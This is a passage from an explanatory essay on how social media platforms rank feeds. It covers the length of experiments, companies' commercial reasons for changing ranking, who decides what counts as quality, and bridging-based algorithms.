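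The case for long experiments is the strongest, because Facebook's and YouTube's results both reversed over time. Even 12 months might be too short, since the public evidence on Facebook includes results after one month and after two years, but none in between. Holdout groups, like ordinary A/B tests, miss harms that reach everyone.

The requirement for a long-term option goes further than the EU's rule on feeds without profiling, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a company has published its weights. Whether a feed serves long-term value depends on how the company measures that value, and retention can reflect habit instead.

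### Why would a company adopt any of this?

A company has a reason to change its ranking when doing so keeps users or advertisers. YouTube says many advertisers refuse to appear beside "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, so each view of one is a lost chance to earn money. Pinterest uses other signals as well as engagement, according to Social Media Today. People with long experience of large platforms made the business case for this approach in Lawfare.

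These reasons apply only when what is good for users is also good for business. If the desktop results held on phones, X would have a commercial reason to try *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, whose users spent about 16% more time on X. Meta would not, because the same algorithm cut time on Facebook by about 7%. X would also have little reason to adopt *Diverse Approval*, which cut use by about 17%. A company will probably need pressure from regulators or from users who leave before it adopts a better feed that reduces use that much.

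### Who decides what counts as good?

Ranking by users' satisfaction can still promote misinformation. YouTube points out that some people are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so it has human raters judge videos against public guidelines, consults doctors on health topics, and trains software to copy these judgements. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This approach limits misinformation but gives the company and its raters considerable power over what people see.

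Surveys can hide that power. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company that tries different wordings until it gets the answers it wants can present its own judgement as that of its users.

Software that rates quality can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped that rating when they found it mostly reflected comment length. They did not systematically check the language model's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would value.

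Bridging based on people's real reactions leaves more of the decision to users. A Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience were more respectful and helpful. But bridging also gives each side something like a veto, so an accurate report of one party's wrongdoing could rank low because that party's supporters dislike it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which a bridging algorithm sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together, while an "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate.

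Platforms could let each user choose between such goals, but whoever sets the default would still decide for most people. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.
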